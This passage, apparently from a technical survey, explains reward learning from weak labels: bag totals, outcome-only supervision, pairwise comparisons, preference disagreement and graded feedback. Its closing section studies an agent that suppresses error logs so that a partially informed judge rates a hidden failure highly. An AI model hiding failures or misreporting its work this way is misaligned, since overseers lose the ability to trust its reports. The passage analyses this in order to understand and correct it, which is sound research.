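The labels average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A model can learn from them because answers that resemble right ones appear in bags with higher totals. In training, an answer labeled 1.5 contributes 1.5 times its loss as a right answer minus 0.5 times its loss as a wrong one. This works for any loss function, but the subtraction can again push the estimated risk below zero. Unlike approvals, totals can be used to estimate the class prior $p$, which is the average share of right answers over all bags.

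The stand-in label varies around the true label with variance $(k-1)p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$, its standard deviation is 0.87 for bags of four and 5 for bags of 100. Averaging the loss within a bag helps little, because all the items in the bag have the same error. The guarantees of Busa-Fekete and colleagues require about $k$ times as many totals as individual labels for the same accuracy.

Most of the variance comes from $k(a-p)$ multiplied by the average difference between the two losses. Since $k(a-p)$ is zero on average, we can subtract this product, using the average difference over all items, without changing the expected risk. The remaining variance does not grow with $k$. The bound on the number of bags in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) also contains no term that grows with the bag size, so a total can be roughly as useful as a single label.

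Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their method on random bags of images, and it did as well as or better than most earlier methods. But accuracy declined somewhat as training went on. They report the best test accuracy each method reached at any point in training, and a developer who has only totals can't tell when to stop to get that accuracy.

It also matters whether the answers in a bag are independent. Suppose the four answers come from one conversation and are all right or all wrong with equal probability. Right answers then still receive a higher label than wrong ones, 2.5 against −1.5, but the gap is 4 instead of 1. If every bag contains exactly two right answers, every answer receives 0.5, so the totals can't show which ones are right.

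### Does matching the totals give the right labels?

A more common method is to train a classifier whose predicted share of positives matches the known share in each bag. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu and colleagues split the question of whether this works into two parts. The first, predicting the shares of new bags, is fairly easy. Their bound on the number of training bags needed grows only with the logarithm of the bag size, so going from bags of four items to bags of 400 raises it by about 70% in a typical case.

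Whether accurate predicted shares imply accurate labels depends on how mixed the bags are. If half the items in every bag are positive, a classifier can match every share exactly and still get every label wrong. This can't happen when nearly all the items in each bag have the same label. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers in a bag are right, and the number the classifier labels right is within 2 of that. It can mistake at most five wrong answers for right ones, so it can mistake at most seven right answers for wrong ones without its count falling too low. At least 88% of its labels are therefore correct. In general, if a share $1-\eta$ of a bag has the same label and the predicted share is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the classifier labels at least $1-2\eta-\varepsilon$ of the items correctly.

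Random bags also help, because mistakes then cancel only by chance. If half of all answers are right and each bag holds four random ones, a classifier that gets every answer wrong matches the total only when two of the four are right, which happens in 37.5% of bags. A classifier that mislabels 10% of answers, with false positives and false negatives equally common, matches 68% of totals, and a perfect one matches all of them. Yu and colleagues show that in this setting, a classifier that matches enough totals must have a low error rate on single items, provided its overall share of positives is right.

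Yu and colleagues also tested bags that nobody had designed, by predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. With one total for each of 15 occupations, the error rate was 18.2%, compared with 24.3% for giving everyone the majority label of their group. With one total for each of five racial groups, the error rate was 24.0%, hardly better than the 24.3% from majority labels. They explain that people's other characteristics were distributed so similarly across the racial groups that most of the bags were redundant.

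Matching shares can also miss the best classifier when the features don't fully determine the label. *Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, where wrong answers are spread evenly and right ones become steadily more common as $x$ rises. If half the answers are right, the best rule accepts everything above 0.5 and errs in 37.5% of cases. Accepting exactly half of the answers, to match the share that are right, moves the cutoff to 0.62 and raises the error rate to 38.2%, a small increase that more data doesn't remove.

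### Totals as noisy labels

Scott and Zhang avoid this problem by turning totals into noisy labels. They take two bags, say one with 80% right answers and one with 30%, and label everything in the first "right" and everything in the second "wrong". Backward correction applies because we know the error rates of these labels, which are 20% in the first bag and 30% in the second. An answer in the first bag gets the loss $1.4\,\ell_+-0.6\,\ell_-$ and one in the second gets $1.6\,\ell_--0.4\,\ell_+$, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the losses for counting it as right and as wrong. The average over both bags is an unbiased estimate of the balanced error, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

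The correction divides by the gap between the two shares, here 0.5, so it is impossible if both bags have the same mix. With many pairs of equal-sized bags, the best weight for a pair is proportional to the square of its gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one with a gap of 0.1.

In small bags, the observed share of right items differs by chance from the underlying rate. With two bags of eight items and underlying rates of 45% and 55%, the bag with the lower rate has the higher observed share 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang therefore merge small bags into large ones. They pair the bags, then put the one with the higher share into a "mostly right" pile and the other into a "mostly wrong" pile. The method is consistent even if the original bags never get larger, as long as the underlying rates vary from bag to bag and the number of piles and the number of bags in each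 pile both grow.

One test on census data used bags in which between 0 and 50% of the items were positive, and measured how often a classifier scored a random positive item above a random negative one. The newer method achieved 87% with bags of eight items and with bags of 512, while an older method fell from 87% to 73%.

*Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* (Zhang, Wang and Scott, 2022) extends the reduction to more than two classes with forward correction. For $C$ classes, it groups $C$ bags at a time. Within a group, no bag's class mix may be a weighted sum of the others', and the population's class mix must be a weighted average of all the bags' mixes with positive weights. This version is also consistent when bag size is bounded. In the experiments, which method did better depended on the type of network. On photographs of ten kinds of object in bags of 32,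 one type reached 80% accuracy with forward correction and 43% with share matching, while another reached 66% with forward correction and 78% with share matching.

All these reductions require the right answers to be of the same kind in every bag, and the same goes for the wrong answers. If the better bag contains answers about tax and the worse bag contains answers about medicine, the classifier may learn to tell tax from medicine rather than right answers from wrong ones.

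A bag can also serve as a kind of candidate set. "Three of four are right" leaves four possibilities, one for each answer that might be wrong. Kobayashi, Mukuta and Harada (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Instance-wise Consistency*, weight these possibilities by the model's own predictions, much as Lv and colleagues weight the labels in a candidate set. If the model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being right, the last answer has a 76% probability of being the wrong one. These weights are never negative, and they differ between the answers, whereas the stand-in label was 1.5 for all four. But the weights are only as accurate as the model's predictions, and the method requires the labels to be independent given the items' features.

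### A single score for a whole chain of steps

In reward learning, the closest equivalent of a bag is a chain of steps with one score at the end. A mathematical solution may have ten steps, but often we know only whether the final answer is right. Researchers call a single score for the outcome outcome supervision, and they call a score for every step process supervision. Step scores take a lot of work because a person has to check each step. The estimators for independent items don't apply to these chains, since a mistake in one step makes later mistakes more likely.

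Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much is lost without step scores. An agent takes $H$ steps. In step $h$ it is in state $s_h$, takes action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$, but the data contain only the total $R$ for each trajectory. They fit a reward function by least squares so that its step rewards add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

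This applies share matching to chains. The total may also be a grade for the final answer, in which case the true reward is zero for every step except the last.

The result depends on how well the data cover what a new policy $\pi$ does. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with two possible actions that lead to the same next state and appear equally often in the data. For a policy that always takes the first action, $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole trajectories is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, because only one trajectory in 1,024 consists entirely of first actions. Many researchers believed that learning from totals required coverage of whole trajectories, which would make it exponentially harder than learning from step scores.

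Jia and colleagues prove that $C$ is enough. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the learned reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions considered, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. In the worst case, even a learner with step scores needs a number of trajectories proportional to $C$. Totals are therefore no harder than step scores, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. In this bound, the required number of trajectories grows with $H^3$, so ten times as many steps may take 1,000 times as much data.

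### Why errors in the steps rarely cancel

The difficulty in the proof is that errors in single steps could cancel in the total. The learned reward might then fit all the data and still be badly wrong for a new policy that combines the steps differently. The central lemma rules this out. For any function $f$ of states and actions with values between −1 and 1, such as the error $r^*-\hat r$, let $f(\tau)$ be its sum over a trajectory. Then, apart from logarithmic factors,

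$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2]\lesssim H^3\,C\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[f(\tau)^2].$$

Suppose the learned reward is 0.2 too high for action $a$ in the first step and 0.2 too low for action $b$. The totals are still correct only if the second step's reward is 0.2 too low after $a$ and 0.2 too high after $b$. But if both actions lead to the same state, the second step's reward can't depend on which action came first. Some totals are then wrong, so correcting the error improves the fit.

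The general argument works the same way. Given the state in the middle of a trajectory, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it, so the variances of the errors on the two parts add up. If the error in the total is always small, the errors on both parts must be nearly constant for every state that is common in the data. States where these errors vary a lot must be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there.

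Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons of two trajectories that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood replaces least squares, and the guarantee covers differences between totals, since adding the same constant to every total doesn't change the comparisons. The bound also gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible totals. This factor is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and 110,000 when $V$ is 5. It grows because when one trajectory is almost always preferred, the choices give little information about how far apart the two totals are. A similar bound holds for direct preference optimization.

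### What remains open about each step

Totals don't determine a unique score for each step. If the learned reward is 0.2 too high for everything in the first step and 0.2 too low for everything in the second, all totals are still correct. Skalse and colleagues call this potential shaping, and it does no harm when we only want to find the best policy. The theorem of Jia and colleagues is about a policy's expected total, which is easier to learn than the labels of single steps. The earlier guarantee for learning single labels from a verdict on four independent items contained a factor of 10 million.

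The ambiguity is much greater for language models. Their state is usually the whole text so far, so two different first steps never lead to the same state. We can therefore choose the scores of all the earlier steps freely and set the last score to give the correct total. A two-step solution with a total of 1 could have step scores of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. The advantage in coverage also disappears. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, covering the last state now means covering the whole trajectory, so $C$ in the ten-step example rises from 2 to 1,024. Their improvement matters more in settings such as robotics, where different paths often lead to the same state.

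Any division of the total gives the same best policy, but some are easier to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that receive one reward for a "bag" of consecutive steps, which may be part or all of a trajectory. The paper proves that this can be solved as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem after redistributing each reward over the steps in its bag. Its reward model uses both earlier and later steps in the bag to estimate how much each step contributed. The model consistently outperformed existing methods in experiments, but better training doesn't show that the steps with high scores were correct.

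One can also score a step by having a policy finish the task from there many times and measuring how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that it matters how one uses the results. Suppose going left leads to two options that each give a reward of 0.6, and going right leads to two options that give 0.7 and 0. The best plan is to go right and choose the option that gives 0.7.

| | Left, then 0.6 | Right, then 0.7 |
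|---|---|---|
| Average payoff after the first step, choosing at random | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Sum of expected payoffs over both steps | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 |
| Sum of improvements over both steps | 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 | −0.125 + 0.35 = 0.225 |

Rewarding each step with the expected payoff after it counts the future twice and favours going left. Rewarding each step with its advantage, which is the improvement it makes to the expected payoff, favours going right. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage under any policy as the reward leads to the best policy. But the advantage measures whether a step helps that particular policy succeed, so a correct first step can have a negative advantage, as going right does here.

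### Finding the wrong step from the final verdict

Experiments show that a language model can still learn to find wrong steps when its only training signal is whether the whole solution is right. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model problems with worked solutions. The model reasoned in writing, labeled each step as valid or not, and judged whether the final answer was correct. It received a reward of 1 if that judgment was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels.

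They tested the method, called TIPS, on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. All the judges in this table started from the same model with four billion parameters:

| Judge | Labels used in training | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 63.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
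| SCAN | step labels estimated from repeated attempts | 61.7 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

A version of the model that reasons longer improved from 60.3% to 85.2%. The two older methods that learn step scores from outcomes did worse than the untrained model. This fits the theory, because outcomes alone do not determine the step scores.

Fan and colleagues explain their success with an inequality. The judge's written reasoning must contain at least

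$$H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

bits of information about which steps are valid. The first term is how uncertain the outcome $D$ is before the judge reasons, given its initial representation $R$ of the solution. The second is the entropy of the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain the outcome remains once we know the validity $Y$ of every step. If right and wrong solutions look equally likely at first, the judge errs 10% of the time and the steps settle the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

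This is too little information to explain how the judge locates errors. Picking out one of ten equally suspect steps takes 3.3 bits, but the bound never exceeds one bit, which is only enough to tell whether there is a mistake somewhere. Much of the judge's ability must come from what the model could already do before training. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its labels without reasoning first, training improved its F1 score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first. An older model's verdicts kept improving during training, but its step labels got worse after an early peak. The researchers suspect that it had found a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

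Better step labels also did little to improve the choice among answers. When the judges chose one of eight solutions to each problem, training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.8% for the shorter-reasoning model and from 72.8% to 73.3% for the other.

The results were weaker on agent tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools. Accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, to between 45% and 49%, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, even when no step it took was clearly invalid. The third term in the inequality is then large. If that term were 0.6 bits, the bound in the example would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

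Medical cases probably resemble agent tasks more than mathematics in this respect. A hospital may eventually learn whether a patient recovered, even if nobody could judge the diagnosis at the time. But patients sometimes recover after a wrong diagnosis and die after a correct one, so the outcome is much weaker evidence about the steps that led to it than it is in mathematics.

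## Can comparisons reveal how good an answer is in absolute terms?

If an AI system writes two answers to our medical question and both are dangerous, it should send neither. A reward model trained on comparisons can't support that decision, because a judge who picks the better of two bad answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two good ones.

The simplest remedy is to let judges reject both answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this option to each comparison and give it a reward of zero, which fixes the additive constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. An answer's reward is then the log-odds of people choosing it over rejecting both. If people choose A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and neither 60% of the time, A's reward is ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 and B's is −1.79. If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the rewards are 1.10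 and 0. Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, because 75% of the people who pick an answer pick A in both.

Some developers already collect this information. According to Rho and Lee, the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has a label for "neither response is valid", but its makers dropped those samples before training. Removing only some of the rejections to balance the data also does harm, because removing half of them raises every reward by ln 2 = 0.69. In the first case, that would lift A from −0.69 to 0, the border of acceptability.

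A reward model's estimates near zero can be inaccurate even when we know where zero lies. In Rho and Lee's test, a small language model continued 1,000 film reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined which continuations were acceptable. With one continuation per prompt, the reward model wrongly accepted 104. When it picked the best of 32, it wrongly accepted 210, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad continuation that the reward model overrates. Raising the threshold above zero and sampling in two batches of 16 reduced the number to 63.

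### Sorting right from wrong without a "reject" option

Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, try to learn from comparisons alone which items are positive. They argue that comparisons avoid disagreements about standards. A strict examiner may fail two essays that a lenient one passes, yet both may agree on which essay is better. However, the comparison doesn't show where to draw the line between pass and fail, which is what the examiners disagreed about.

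To recover the line, they assume the pairs arise as follows. Two answers are drawn independently, and a labeller knows whether each is right. She keeps the pair in the order drawn if both are right, both are wrong, or only the first is right. If only the second is right, she discards the pair. She could swap the two answers instead, but the formulas below are for discarding. We call the first answer in each remaining pair the winner and the second the loser.

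If half of all answers are right, the four combinations are equally common and three of them remain. The winner is right in two of these three and the loser in one. For a general class prior $\pi$, let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of right and wrong answers. The distributions of winners and losers are then

$$\tilde p_+=\frac{\pi p_++(1-\pi)^2p_-}{1-\pi+\pi^2},\qquad \tilde p_-=\frac{\pi^2p_++(1-\pi)p_-}{1-\pi+\pi^2}.$$

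Winners and losers are therefore like two bags with different shares of right answers. Solving for the original distributions gives

$$p_+=\frac{\tilde p_+-(1-\pi)\tilde p_-}{\pi},\qquad p_-=\frac{\tilde p_--\pi\tilde p_+}{1-\pi},$$

and substituting these into the risk gives

$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{\text{winners}}\big[\ell(f(x),+)-\pi\,\ell(f(x),-)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{losers}}\big[\ell(f(x),-)-(1-\pi)\,\ell(f(x),+)\big].$$

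Feng and colleagues prove that minimizing the sample version of this risk is consistent, with an error that shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. As with other weak labels, the risk estimate needs a correction to keep it from falling below zero.

The formula is simplest when half of the answers are right ($\pi=\tfrac12$). If a classifier accepts a share $a$ of the winners and $b$ of the losers, its estimated error rate is $\tfrac12-\tfrac32(a-b)$. A perfect classifier accepts two thirds of the winners and one third of the losers, so its estimated error rate is zero. The estimate depends only on the gap $a-b$, so a developer can train a classifier to tell winners from losers. For other values of $\pi$, the best classifier accepts an answer only if answers like it are more than $(2-\pi)/(1+\pi)$ times as common among winners as among losers. This threshold is 1.5 when 20% of answers are right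 and 0.67 when 80% are.

The comparisons don't show which ratio to use. Suppose 55% of winners and 45% of losers cite a source, and this is the only feature we observe. All three rows of this table lead to exactly the same distribution of pairs:

| Share of all answers that are right | Right among answers with a source | Right among answers without one | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 2% | Reject both kinds |
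| 50% | 65% | 35% | Accept only answers with a source |
| 80% | 98% | 64% | Accept both kinds |

A sample of answers from before the labeller discarded any pairs would show which case holds, since 53%, 50% or 47% of them would cite a source. But this works only because she discards pairs in a particular way. Suppose she swaps the answers instead, and two kinds of answer are right with probabilities $q$ and $q'$. The first kind then beats the second with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(q-q')$. Adding the same amount to both $q$ and $q'$ leaves this unchanged, so the absolute level is again unknown. The prior has to come from elsewhere, and estimating it from approvals, for example, requires an assumption, such as the existence of an anchor set.

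This process also differs from the Bradley–Terry model in that a right answer never loses to a wrong one and the order of two right answers is random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, right answers sometimes lose, and two right answers can have very different rewards. The difference matters when judges can't recognise the right answer. If every pair contains one right and one wrong answer and the wrong one wins 70% of the time, the formula estimates an error rate of 110% for a perfect classifier and −10% for one that gets everything wrong.

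### Would exact differences help?

A more informed judge might say how much more likely one answer is to be right than another. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, study such labels. For two items $x$ and $x'$, the label is

$$c=P(\text{positive}\mid x')-P(\text{positive}\mid x).$$

They suggest that a doctor may find it easier to estimate the difference between two patients' risks of a disease than either risk alone. The two items in each pair are drawn independently from the population, and all pairs are kept.

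If we hold $x$ fixed and average over its partners, $P(\text{positive}\mid x')$ averages to the class prior $\pi$. The quantity $\pi-c$ therefore equals, on average, the probability that $x$ is positive. This leads to an unbiased risk estimate, which is the average of

$$(\pi-c)\,\ell(f(x),+)+(1-\pi-c)\,\ell(f(x'),-)$$

and the same expression with the two items swapped and the sign of $c$ reversed.

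The formula still includes the prior, even though the labels now give exact differences. If an answer is on average 30 percentage points more likely to be right than a randomly chosen one, it is right with probability 80% when half of all answers are right, but only 50% when a fifth are. Wang and colleagues prove that an error of 0.1 in the prior adds at most 0.4 times the largest possible loss to their bound on the excess risk, and an average error of 0.1 in the differences adds the same amount. When the loss is either 0 or 1, 0.4 is already a large error rate.

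Unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the differences between them can limit their absolute values. If two answers' probabilities of being right differ by 100 percentage points, one answer must be certainly right and the other certainly wrong, and the remaining differences then determine every other answer's probability. Smaller differences only narrow the range of possible probabilities.

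### Winners show the percentile, not the value

Quality is often a matter of degree, as with exam scores. In *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019) consider a learner who knows the distribution of scores but not which item has which score. Their example is income, which an agency may publish only anonymously. The learner also has comparisons that show which of two randomly drawn items has the higher score.

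Let $F(y)$ be the share of items with a value of at most $y$, so that an item with value $y$ beats a random opponent with probability $F(y)$. Since half of all the items in the comparisons are winners, an item with value $y$ is $2F(y)$ times as common among winners as in the population. For any function $g$ of the features, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_{\text{winners}}[g(X)]=2\,\mathbb E[F(Y)\,g(X)].$$

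The winners therefore determine the average of $F(Y)$ for each kind of answer, which is its expected percentile. If a kind of answer is 1.5 times as common among winners as among all answers, its expected percentile is 75.

This is enough for an unbiased risk estimate when the values are uniformly distributed. The squared error of a prediction $h(X)$ is

$$\mathbb E[(h(X)-Y)^2]=\mathbb E[h(X)^2]-2\,\mathbb E[Y\,h(X)]+\mathbb E[Y^2].$$

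We can estimate the first term from unlabeled items, and the last doesn't depend on the prediction. Only the middle term depends on which value belongs to which item. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, then $F(Y)=Y$, and the middle term is minus the average prediction for the winners. The values are uniform, for example, when the target is a percentile, as when a lender wants to know how an applicant's credit compares with everyone else's. But a percentile is still relative, so the least dangerous answer in a population of dangerous answers has the highest percentile.

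For other distributions, Xu and colleagues prove that no method always works. They construct two situations with the same features, distribution of values and comparisons, but different average values for the same features. Both situations have two equally common kinds of item. One third of the values lie between 0 and 1, one third between 1 and 2, and one third between 3 and 4.

| | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 3 and 4 | Average value | Wins against random items |
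|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation, both kinds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.83 | 50% |
| Second situation, first kind | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 50% |
| Second situation, second kind | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1.92 | 50% |

In the second situation, the second kind has more low values and more high ones. The extra low and high values cancel in the comparisons, which depend only on order, but not in the average, because the high values are further from the middle than the low ones. So even with unlimited comparisons, we couldn't tell the two situations apart.

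The proof requires items with the same features to have different values. If the features determined the value exactly, the expected percentile would be the item's actual percentile, and we could use the known distribution to convert it into a value. One of the paper's two methods converts percentiles this way, with an error that grows with the noise in the values. The other approximates the middle term of the squared error by a weighted sum of the averages for winners and losers.

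Both methods worked well on nine standard datasets, including house prices and wine ratings. With linear models and 5,000 comparisons, the weighted-sum method's squared error was within 8% of that of ordinary regression trained on the true values for eight datasets, and 20% higher for house prices. When the researchers converted a standard ranking method's order into values, the errors were 2.7 to 18 times as large as ordinary regression's. The impossibility result therefore needn't cause large errors in practice. But the researchers generated the comparisons from the true values, so none was wrong, and they knew the values' distribution. Developers of reward models rarely have equivalent information, such as the scores experts would give to a random sample of answers.

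### One reward for people who disagree

The expected percentile also appears when a developer fits one reward to comparisons from different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others.

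This is because, apart from a small regularization term, maximum likelihood makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its average observed win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers must have the same order by reward as by observed win rate.

The Borda count is also an average percentile. For each person, we find the share of answers that they value less than this one, then average over people. Like a voting rule, this gives everyone's rankings equal weight, however strongly they feel. The answer with the highest Borda count may therefore not be the one with the highest average value. Suppose 60% of users want a detailed explanation and 40% want a short one:

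| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Short, with a mistake | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The detailed answer has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the short answer has the highest Borda count, because everybody prefers it to the copy with a mistake. The fitted reward of the short answer is about 0.3 higher than that of the detailed one, so the model predicts that 42% of people prefer the detailed answer, when 60% do. Without the copy with a mistake, which nobody wants, the detailed answer would have the higher reward. Many judgments of the same pair would reveal this misfit, but a typical dataset has only one judgment per pair.

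People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the short answer with a mistake to the one without, the short answer's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and the detailed answer would win.

No other way of processing these comparisons can reliably find the answer with the highest average value. If the detailed answer were worth 4 instead of 10 to the 60%, its average value would be 2.8, less than the short answer's, but every comparison would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with hidden context don't determine the order of average values. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. This condition fails when one answer matters far more to a minority than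 to everyone else. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These wealthier students slightly prefer other content to information about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

Knowing who made each comparison helps reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many Bradley–Terry comparisons from one person would reveal the strength of that person's preferences, unlike comparisons from a mixture of unidentified people, who may each contribute only one. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues record an anonymous identifier for each judge. Their reward model learns features that all judges share and a separate set of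 weights for each judge, and it can estimate a new user's weights from a few comparisons. A developer who wants a single answer for everybody still has to decide how to weigh one person's reward against another's.

When the context is unknown, a reward model can at least detect that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested these models on a public dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The jailbreak rate below is calculated on prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and is the share of them for which the reward model scores a harmful response higher than a safe one.

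| Reward model | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distribution, both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distribution, both, scored by its low end | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Scoring each response by the first percentile of its predicted distribution lowered the jailbreak rate. Predicting the distribution didn't lower it by itself. The first-percentile score penalizes responses that some judges would strongly dislike. Using it is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and it would also penalize an answer that is excellent for most people and useless to a few.

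### "Slightly better" and "about the same"

Judges can often say more than which answer they prefer. When Meta trained Llama 3, annotators chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the developers treated the two strongest levels as the same and discarded the rest. They propose to turn each level into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and to train the reward model on the loss

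$$-Z\ln\sigma(d)-(1-Z)\ln\sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. A tie counts as 0.5 and "slightly better" as 0.75, for example. If every judge called the first answer slightly better, the best fit would be $d=\ln 3=1.10$.

The method requires that the average of $Z$ over judges equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer this answer. Without that instruction, the condition can easily fail. In the earlier spelling example, nearly everybody prefers the corrected answer, but most would call it only slightly better, so the label would be 0.75 although the share is close to 1. The resulting reward difference might be a better measure of how much the correction is worth, but it would no longer have the meaning the theory gives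 it.

If the condition holds, graded labels are less noisy than binary ones and lead to the same reward with unlimited data. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. Binary labels have a variance of 0.16. If judges instead call it a tie 40% of the time and the first answer better 60% of the time, the average is still 0.8, counting a tie as 0.5, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and this gives tighter bounds on the error.

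They tested the idea with labels simulated from a larger reward model, which made the condition true by construction. The smaller reward models were then evaluated on RewardBench, a public test with different data:

| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
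| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

On new examples from the training dataset, the differences were less than one percentage point.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties hardly changed Llama's accuracy on RewardBench and raised Gemma's from 83.2% to 84.9%, while larger shares gave mixed results. The predicted probabilities improved much more clearly. With a quarter of the pairs tied, Llama's average loss against the larger model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33, so the ties mainly corrected exaggerated reward differences.

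When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a reward model can fit ties perfectly by giving every answer the same reward. A tie is also labeled 0.5 whether both answers are excellent or both are dangerous. To teach the reward model that difference, a developer has to let judges mark which kind of tie it is.

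## What happens when people's ignorance is systematic and its form unknown?

Judges can mark both answers as dangerous only if they recognise the danger. If they all overlook it, asking more judges doesn't help. To correct for such oversights, we would have to know how often they happen, and most of the proofs so far assume either that we know this rate or that it is the same for all items in a class.

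*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies judges who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge reads only the log, where a failed installation leaves no trace if the agent suppresses error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped after installing them or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

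Suppose the true return (the total reward of a history) is 1 for stopping after the drivers, 11 for installing CUDA as well, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one. A judge who sees the short log believes with probability $b$ that it hides a failure, so she expects a return of $(1-b)-5b=1-6b$. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with expected returns in place of true ones. An ordinary reward model is trained as if she had seen everything, so it learns the value $1-6b$ for both stopping after the drivers and the hidden failure.

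| What the agent does after the drivers | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, $b$ = 50% | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, $b$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

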